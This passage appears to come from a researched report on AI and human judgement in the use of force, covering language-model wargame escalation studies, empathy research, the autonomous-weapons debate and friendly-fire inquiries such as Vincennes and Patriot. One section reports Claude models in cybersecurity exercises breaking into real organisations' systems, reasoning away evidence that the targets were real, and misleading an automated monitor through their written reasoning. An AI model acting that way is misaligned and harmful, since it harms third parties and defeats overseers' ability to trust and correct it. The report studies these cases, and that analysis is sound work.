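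The experts and all three models changed their plans when China's stance changed, so the models responded to an important part of the context. But describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what a simulated team did, and the simulated players agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically.

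OpenAI has since replaced all three models several times, and the later ones can reason at length before they answer. The counts of matching actions are therefore of little use for judging current systems. The design is still worth copying because it gave experts and machines the same briefing and options.

### Why the escalation figures disagree

More researchers have let models play without people, and their results range from extreme caution to frequent nuclear war.

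| Work | What counted as escalation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | A nuclear threat or strike in a single decision | 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model |
| Payne, 2026 | Reaching the level of tactical nuclear use during a game | 64% to 86% of games, depending on the model |
| *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, 2025 | Choosing "escalate" in a crisis described in English | One of more than 700 decisions |
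| *Escalation Risks from Language Models*, 2024 | A rise in the average severity of actions | An initial rise in all five models |

Jensen's and Payne's figures are closer than they look, because Jensen's models made one choice at a time, while Payne's open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average. A model with an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on any one turn has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns, if the turns are independent.

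The rest comes largely from how the researchers described the situation. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that words such as "border dispute" and "diplomacy" prompt models to act like responsible statesmen. It calls earlier warnings, such as those in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), too simple. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

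Jensen and colleagues also changed only the name of the country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when that country was North Korea. This might be sensible use of context, since North Korea has fewer other means of defence, or it might be a stereotype from the training data. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

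Deadlines had the largest effect. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every time, and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In games with a deadline, it won three-quarters of the time and its median peak was 900. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. For GPT-5.2, a deadline was a fact in the scenario that made waiting a losing strategy. It didn't reduce the model's opportunity to think, as a deadline does for a person.

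No model in Payne's tournament ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight options on the ladder were concessions or surrender. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a plausible reason. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate states' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts are rarely published. Panda and Reddie also object that games between models show only how models behave, not how people would. The games therefore cannot show that human leaders would have been more restrained, but they do give militaries a reason to test a model on their own scenarios, in several wordings, before asking it for options in a crisis.

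### Evidence that the exercise was real

A model's reading of its situation had real consequences in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. The company had given Claude models cybersecurity exercises and told them they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's main concern was what it calls biased reasoning. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the task's history, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence, but interpreted it less well during a task that it could continue only if the evidence was wrong. In reruns with stronger evidence, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted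 much as before, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

A second model checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. The model explained away evidence by supposing that the entire internet had been copied, which is much like the second of Sharkey's liabilities, inventing a cause that fits the story. Sharkey's remedy for people is time to deliberate, but these models had plenty of time, as each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work.

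The comparison with people has limits, because the models' instructions contained a false statement from a source they had reason to trust. A soldier whose instructors had promised that an exercise was harmless might also be slow to doubt it. A false briefing that a district is empty of civilians could mislead targeting software in the same way. The software would then need to give proper weight to contrary evidence, such as washing on a line or a child on a bicycle.

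Anthropic also withdrew its July statement that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, concluding in September that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake in a later test, concluding from Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An officer who checks a recommendation by reading the software's explanation could be misled in the same way.

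The problem seems to be shrinking. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the test was a simulation.

### How much of the human advantage is left

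None of these studies gave people and current models the same task and scored both on detecting their own errors. The people judged flashes of light or tried to remember pictures, while the models answered test questions or made decisions for imaginary countries. It is therefore unknown how large any human advantage in metacognition is.

The gap between people and AI has narrowed most in using context that someone has put into words. Models can follow a briefing, respond to a change in an opponent's stance and play a recognisable adversary. Like people, they can also estimate their own average reliability fairly well.

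People still seem better than models at knowing their own particular gaps, such as a valley they have never visited or a weapon they have never used. They can also look for evidence that the briefing left out. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) overstates the limits of current systems when it argues that models cannot know whether relevant context is missing. One of Anthropic's models investigated whether its surroundings were real, but it reached the wrong conclusion, which suggests that nobody should depend on this ability yet.

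Both human advantages depend on having time and a source of information other than the software, such as a live view of the street or a call to someone who knows the street.

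## Empathy, fear and anger in decisions to use force

Many opponents of autonomous weapons give empathy as a main reason for leaving decisions to kill with people, though Noel Sharkey's table of human strengths does not include it. The word "empathy" covers three abilities: recognising what someone else feels, expressing concern for them, and being moved by their situation to act or to hold back.

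A person can recognise someone's fear, feel concern for them, or hold back from harming them without doing the other two. A skilled interrogator may recognise a prisoner's fear and sound sympathetic without wanting to relieve it. A soldier may hold fire because the rules forbid shooting, and feel nothing for the person in the rifle's sights. Whether the soldier holds back matters most to that person, and it is also the hardest of the three to test.

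### AI replies that people rate as compassionate

AI is good at expressing concern in writing. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated how compassionate and how impersonal each reply was and how well it reflected the emotional state of the person who wrote the account, then chose the better reply.

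In the first two experiments, with 54 and 197 participants, the human replies came from five people whom the researchers chose from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. In the other two, with 247 and 58 participants, five volunteers at Toronto crisis lines wrote the human replies. In all four, participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when labels showed which replies came from AI. However, the crisis volunteers had trained for telephone calls, and the participants were judging replies to other people's experiences.

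These results are mainly evidence about expressing concern. They also provide some evidence about recognising feelings, since a reply that misread the account would probably have scored badly. But the accounts described the experiences in words, and a weapon's camera may show only a person's posture or walk. The experiments did not test whether concern for someone would make an AI hold back, because GPT-4 gave up nothing by writing kindly, whereas a soldier who spares an enemy may put comrades at risk.

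### Mercy, surrender and refused orders

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller cites a well-known example of mercy from the philosopher Michael Walzer. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. The law allowed them to kill him, but they talked it over and scared him away. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where the trenches were.

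The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus sees such cases as a reason to keep a person at the point where force is used, because a person is free not to pull the trigger. Heller replies that nobody knows what the German did next, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that soldiers can judge people's intentions partly by understanding their emotional state, and that only a soldier with emotions can do this. The experiments on written replies count against the second claim, because GPT-4 responded well to people's feelings and few researchers would say that it shared them. Heller adds that the law relies mostly on visible signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

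People can also refuse an unlawful order or stop others from carrying one out. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and villagers and had some of them flown to safety. Less dramatic interventions may be fairly common. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 397 American soldiers in Iraq. Thirty-four said they had seen someone in their unit mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so.

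Heller points out that soldiers can also obey unlawful orders, as many did at My Lai, and believes they obey far more often than they refuse. He suggests that programmers could prevent a weapon from attacking anyone it identified as a civilian. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed storing the laws of war in a robot's long-term memory, where changing them would require two-key authorisation.

Such a ban would protect only people whom the machine correctly identified as civilians, and whoever controlled the machine's software could lift it. A commander who wants soldiers to commit a massacre needs many of them to cooperate. If each of 30 soldiers has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. In practice, loyalty and fear of punishment make soldiers' choices depend on each other, and one refusal may not save anyone.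 But 30 robots with the same software would probably all obey or all refuse, so the decision would rest with the few people who controlled that software.

### Arkin's case and the surveys from Iraq

Arkin argues that human emotions cause many war crimes. Soldiers who have lost friends may want revenge, frightened soldiers shoot too soon, and soldiers who see the enemy as less than human find cruelty easier. A robot can be built without anger or fear. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is surer of its target, even if waiting means the enemy destroys it.

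US Army surveys of troops give this argument some support. In 2006 Army specialists questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). It was the first of these surveys to ask about ethics. The table gives the percentages who agreed with three statements, as reported by Wood (2007) in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, by the campaign group Human Rights First, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

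| Statement | Soldiers | Marines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% | Wood |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% | Human Rights First |
| Torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% | Los Angeles Times |

About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a non-combatant, when it was not necessary. Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property.

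The next survey, of 2,195 soldiers in 2007, had similar results. In Warner and colleagues' combined figures, 34% of soldiers reported insulting or cursing at non-combatants, 14% damaging property unnecessarily and 6% hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. The official report by Mental Health Advisory Team V (2008) found that misconduct was more common among soldiers who had been through more combat. Seeing dead or badly injured Americans was one of the experiences most closely associated with insulting civilians, which fits Arkin's point about revenge.

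Anger may not be the main cause, however. Soldiers who see the most fighting also have more reason to be angry and more contact with civilians. When Warner and colleagues accounted for several such factors, the amount of combat still predicted mistreatment, but post-traumatic stress disorder did not. They did not measure anger separately.

Some harm to civilians also comes from policy. *Harming Civilians or Prisoners* compares American veterans who said they had harmed civilians or prisoners with other veterans. Many incidents involving civilians seem to have happened while troops carried out a policy of clearing people from areas thought to be under enemy control. The veterans who reported doing harm had seen much heavier combat but otherwise differed little from the others. A robot without anger could carry out the same policy, perhaps more thoroughly than troops would.

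### Heller's idealised human

Heller's main complaint is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He cites experiments on people under stress. In one, exhausting simulated combat impaired the thinking of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than drunkenness would have. In another, anxiety cut experienced infantry soldiers' shooting accuracy by 20% to 40%. In a third, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxiety almost doubled their share of wrong responses, to nearly 20%.

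Not every experiment finds such an effect. The threat of an electric shock made the military volunteers in the previous section respond sooner, but they told friend from foe as well as before.

Heller also thinks training can do little about these failures. He cites US Army and Canadian reviews which found that teaching people about their biases rarely helps, and that soldiers under fire have no time for the recommended techniques. In a simulation of ship air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

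Training may do more for soldiers' conduct than for their judgement under fire. After the 2007 survey, one American division in Iraq had officers and sergeants lead 60- to 90-minute discussions using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, but this drop could have been due to chance.

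The study did not assign the training at random. Soldiers who had just heard their leaders condemn misconduct may have been less willing to admit to it. Misconduct tended to decline late in a deployment, according to Mental Health Advisory Team V, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But the second group had seen more of several kinds of combat, which should have made its answers worse. The study is therefore moderate evidence that armies can improve how soldiers treat civilians.

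Two replies to Heller appeared in 2024. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic said that he treated human soldiers as beyond redemption and trusted an overhyped technology too much. They expected poor data to make the weapons unreliable. Marta Bo argued that nobody has good figures on human targeting errors to compare with machine errors, and that a test on sample data may not predict how a weapon performs in a new situation. She also thought the comparison missed the point, because armed forces mostly plan to have people and machines work together.

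Heller replied in 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He agreed that companies exaggerate and that his own forecasts might be too optimistic. But he argued that most of the objections also apply to people, since soldiers too learn from a limited set of situations and then face new ones. Armies can train a machine on far more situations, and its training does not have to reproduce the fear of death, which no exercise for soldiers can do. On people and machines working together, he wrote that people should be in the loop only when the weapon cannot be trusted.

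The 2025 essay is more cautious than the 2023 article. The article calls it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The essay calls this a prediction that could be wrong. It says machines may soon do better in the air and at sea, but may need decades to match soldiers in close fighting in cities, and might never do so.

### From human failure to machine success

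Heller is right that critics should compare machines with real soldiers. But evidence that soldiers make many mistakes does not show that machines would make fewer.

Suppose an officer wrongly shoots at surrendering people 10% of the time when calm and 20% of the time when afraid, on average across all conditions. A machine feels no fear, but its error rate may still differ from the calm officer's. It might wrongly shoot 5% of the time in clear conditions and 30% of the time in smoke. It would then do better than the frightened officer if more than 40% of encounters happened in clear conditions, but better than the calm officer only if more than 80% did. Researchers cannot learn the machine's error rates from experiments on officers.

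Heller's evidence about machines is much thinner than his evidence about people. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy. Machine vision has improved since then, but recognising a jacket in a product photograph is easier than recognising a muddy uniform on someone trying to hide. His human subjects were often exhausted or frightened, so a fair comparison would test the machine in equally bad conditions, such as smoke, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to fool it.

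One of Heller's figures also weakens Arkin's argument. To show that compassion would save few civilians, Heller cites an estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. Another estimate, for Afghanistan alone, is 50%. Compassion cannot prevent those deaths, because the soldier believes the target is an enemy. But a lack of anger would not prevent most of them either, unless anger or fear had caused the mistake. Better identification would help, and a machine that identified targets better could advise a soldier without authority to fire.

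A lack of human emotion does not guarantee restraint either. The language models in Payne's simulated crises had lost no friends and had no lives to protect, yet most of their games reached tactical nuclear use.

The argument that machines would succeed where soldiers fail is most convincing when emotion directly impairs a skill that machines already have. Anxiety, for instance, worsens a soldier's aim but not a guided weapon's. The argument is least convincing when soldiers struggle to work out who someone is or what they intend.

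### The argument from dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than humans. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". On this view, a person should make a new decision each time, because otherwise killing becomes a mechanical process and the victim is treated as an object. Some participants at the ICRC's 2014 meeting argued that how people are killed matters even when they are lawful targets.

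The argument from dignity concerns weapons that kill people, so it has little force against ship defences that shoot down missiles. It is also separate from the argument about mercy, which rests on the hope that a person will sometimes decide not to shoot. Someone who appeals to dignity wants a person to decide even if the answer is always to shoot.

Heller objects that people have accepted similar weapons for decades. During the Cold War, the US Navy had a deep-water mine that listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came within range. Bomber crews at 25,000 feet do not see their victims as individuals either. He adds that an autonomous weapon does not really decide anything, because people choose what kinds of target it will attack. He also says that a victim might prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to a slow one from a badly aimed bullet.

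These objections show that a defender of the dignity argument must either explain what makes autonomous weapons different or condemn many older weapons too. They do not refute the argument, because a defender could condemn the older weapons, or could reply that a bomber crew at least knows when it is killing people. Heller himself writes of the strictest versions that "there is no way to rebut such arguments", since people either accept their premises or do not.

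Performance data cannot settle the matter, because the two sides could agree on every figure and still disagree. Suppose trials showed that in one kind of operation soldiers would wrongly kill 15 civilians and a machine would wrongly kill 10. Someone who thinks that killing by machine is always wrong would still reject it. Someone who thinks that it is wrong but that saving enough lives could justify it would have to judge whether saving five lives outweighs the harm to dignity, and the trials could not show that.

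Many people who care about dignity seem willing to make such trade-offs. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, accepts that the case for using them would be strong if they killed fewer non-combatants. Duncan Purves and colleagues write that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their moral objection. Performance data matters a great deal to people with views like these, although it cannot determine how large a reduction in deaths would be enough to outweigh their objections.

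### What soldiers' answers and stories can show

The surveys are useful evidence about how soldiers treat civilians, but they do not measure decisions to fire. The questions about soldiers' own conduct covered insults, property damage, and hitting or kicking, but not unlawful killing. On the closest item, about 5% of respondents in 2007 said that members of their unit had ignored the rules of engagement. Soldiers also had to judge their own behaviour, because the questions included the phrase "when it was not necessary". Warner and colleagues explain that the survey used such subjective wording to encourage honest answers.

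The answers about attitudes are even less direct evidence of behaviour. Mental Health Advisory Team V warned that attitudes predict behaviour only weakly and that nobody had validated its ethics questions. Soldiers rated the statement about dignity and respect on a five-point scale, so those who did not agree with it may include some who had no firm opinion.

Testimony such as the Anzio story can show that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, but not how often. Killings leave bodies and sometimes lead to investigations, whereas a decision not to shoot usually leaves no trace unless someone writes about it. Heller cites statistics from Vietnam indicating that about 90% of American soldiers fired at the enemy in combat, and concludes that merciful exceptions are too rare to matter much. But the figure does not show how many of the other 10% held their fire out of mercy,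 how many did so out of fear, and how many never had a clear shot. It also does not show whether those who did fire had spared someone on another day.

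## Investigations of wrongful shootdowns and a false nuclear alarm

When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, investigators can compare the crew's memories with the computer records, and can often work out whether the machine or the people made the mistake.

Most of these cases involve a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship, fighter or missile battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft being queried answers with a code. Military aircraft use several codes, one of which they share with airliners. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

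### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder code on tape throughout the flight. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

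The airliner left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July. Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The table compares the tapes with what the crew said and did.

| Time (GMT) | What the tapes recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
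| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 nautical miles away, civilian code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Civilian code only, about 6,200 feet | An operator reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet and climbing | An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand in reply |
| 06:52 | 10,000 feet and climbing, 20 miles away | The captain held fire, despite an earlier plan to shoot at this range |
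| 06:53 | 11,000 feet and climbing, about 15 miles away | An operator began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | Nearly 13,000 feet and climbing, 10 miles away | The ship fired two missiles |

The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. He focused on the boats for most of that time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room.

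The report of an F-14 probably came from a query aimed at the wrong place. The operator who checked IFF codes had selected the aircraft as it left the runway. Its symbol moved across the screen as it flew towards the ship, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept checking for replies from around the airport. A layer of air over the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, as in the ship-defence trial described earlier, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. Investigators found this plausible but could not confirm it.

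The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator's own screen showed the height rising. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the operator confused the range, which was falling, with the height. Several of the crew firmly remembered a height of about 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

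The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the height on a screen directly in front of him. He told investigators that data "to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" who had proved reliable before. This resembles automation bias, except that he relied on colleagues rather than a machine.

The crew tried some other checks. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the dark control room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The ship also broadcast repeated warnings. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, only one transmission was so clear that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

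### Whether Aegis had identified the airliner

The official inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system correctly measured the airliner's height, speed, course and code. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being ...". People supplied both labels, "assumed enemy" and "F-14". The inquiry therefore supports only part of a common version of this story, in which the system correctly identified the airliner and the crew ignored it.

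Even the correct data were ambiguous. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the civilian code and flew along airline routes. The airliner's speed of about 380 knots was normal for both an Airbus and an F-14 on patrol, and the radar could not show an aircraft's size. The airliner's steady climb was the best clue that it was harmless. Fogarty concluded that a captain who had relied on the system's data alone "might not have engaged".

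The commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have settled the issue, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist's view seems stronger, because Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent and recommended treating aircraft above 25,000 feet as harmless.

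Because of the ship's design, the crew also had to do a job that suits a computer. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and the smaller consoles showed it as a number. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one, in a noisy room during a battle. A computer does that subtraction instantly and without error. Crowe recommended that the large screens display the word "ascending" or "descending".

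USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and two of its crew judged it to be a civilian flight. Its captain, who was under less pressure from the gunboats, decided the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to Sides, it was emitting no military radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. Experts list this kind of reasoning from context as a human strength. But the captain then turned to another aircraft, and the doubt did not reach Rogers in time. On Vincennes, an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the only response was a raised hand.

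Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. All three officers found that Rogers acted reasonably on the information he had, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran. The American military was judging itself, so its findings about blame deserve less weight than the data from the tapes, which contradicted the ship's first report.

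### Northern Iraq, 1994

Fogarty had called visual identification "the only positive means" of telling a civilian or friendly aircraft from an enemy. It failed six years later, in April 1994. Two American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq found two helicopters on radar. Their IFF equipment gave no reliable friendly reply, so they flew past to identify the helicopters by sight. They mistook them for Soviet-made Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks with external fuel tanks, and all 26 people aboard died.

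The fighter pilots had several minutes and nobody was attacking them, so haste explains their mistake less well than it explains the Vincennes crew's. They did not expect friendly helicopters in the area. Controllers in a radar plane had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the fighter pilots. Military investigators blamed the misidentification, the controllers' failure to intervene, and poor coordination between the helicopter and fighter units.

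No automated weapon was involved, and two pilots checked the target by eye. The second check did not help much, perhaps because the second pilot already knew what the first believed.

### Patriot, 2003

The Vincennes crew misread correct data from their ship's system, but in two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the first error came from the machine. US batteries of Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

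John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. The designers took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where anything friendly was unlikely to be. Patriot, however, works in the same airspace as ordinary aircraft.

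The army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The general who asked Hawley to study the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In automatic mode, operators can influence the process at only a few points, and at each they have little time to notice a mistake, understand it and use the veto.

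The Patriot system's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. The Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The battery also lacked equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot, so they kept the launchers on standby, but they left the software in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18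 instead.

The commanders had added a human decision to make the system safer, and nothing fired until a person gave an order. But that person did not know, or had forgotten, what the machine would do next. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers the board's reasoning hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft.

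### Forty-one false alarms and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft in the 30 days of the campaign, and nine missile attacks on areas that Patriot was defending. When there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile attack, even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms.

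Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises every real missile and mistakes 0.1% of friendly flights for missiles. The 41,000 flights would then produce 41 false alarms and the attacks would produce nine real ones, so only 18% of the alarms would be real.

In general, if there are *n* friendly flights, *m* missiles and a misidentification rate of *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *m*/(*m* + *fn*). The table shows how that share changes with better software or a heavier attack.

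| Friendly flights | Misidentification rate | False alarms | Real missiles | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 0.01% | About 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 41,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 900 | 96% |

The first and last rows describe the same software, but an operator should doubt most of its alarms in the first case and hardly any in the last. Similarly, the Defense Science Board thought that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the 2003 campaign.

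Ignoring every alarm would also have been dangerous. An operator who rejected all 50 would have been right 41 times but let nine missiles through, and commanders feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads. Even a very good human check would leave serious risks of both firing on friendly aircraft and missing real missiles. If an operator rejected 95% of the false alarms but also mistakenly rejected 5% of the real ones, about two friendly aircraft would still come under fire, and the chance of letting at least one missile through would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

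The real rate of wrongful firing was much lower than 0.1%, with two losses in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. The software's error rate could have been higher than this, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery and crews may have caught other mistakes. It could also have been lower, since several of the roughly 60 batteries could observe the same flight, and each observation was another chance for an error. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

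It also found that the military IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so crews that doubted the software often had nobody to ask. Still, Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths. The automation worked as intended against missiles, but the shootdowns came from using it where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

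### Hawley on undertrained crews

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the information did not reach the people who trained its crews. The air-defence branch's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of drills, which crews could perform well without learning to recognise a false track. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

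Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew has too little training, because the crew can't tell when to use its veto. A military could meet a legal requirement for human control just by having an operator present, even a poorly trained one.

*Patriot Wars* sets out three remedies. Crews must accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience when to trust it. They need long practice with difficult cases to develop expertise. Developers should also test early versions with skilled operators, while they can still change the design.

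The Army adopted some of this. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Even much better training might not be enough. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. People monitor badly, as Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951, and they lose track of events they are not directing. Hawley admits that he no longer knows what adequate training for this job would be. He would still use high automation against a mass missile attack, where people who intervened too often would do harm.

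Hawley has a personal stake in this account because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. An investigator who read it after the war said Hawley had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, and admits that they are very poor at predicting when or how often. His warning was therefore good evidence that crews would trust Patriot too much, but a commander could not have used it to estimate how many aircraft would be lost as a result.

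### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed within about 100 feet of the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy published its findings in December 2025.

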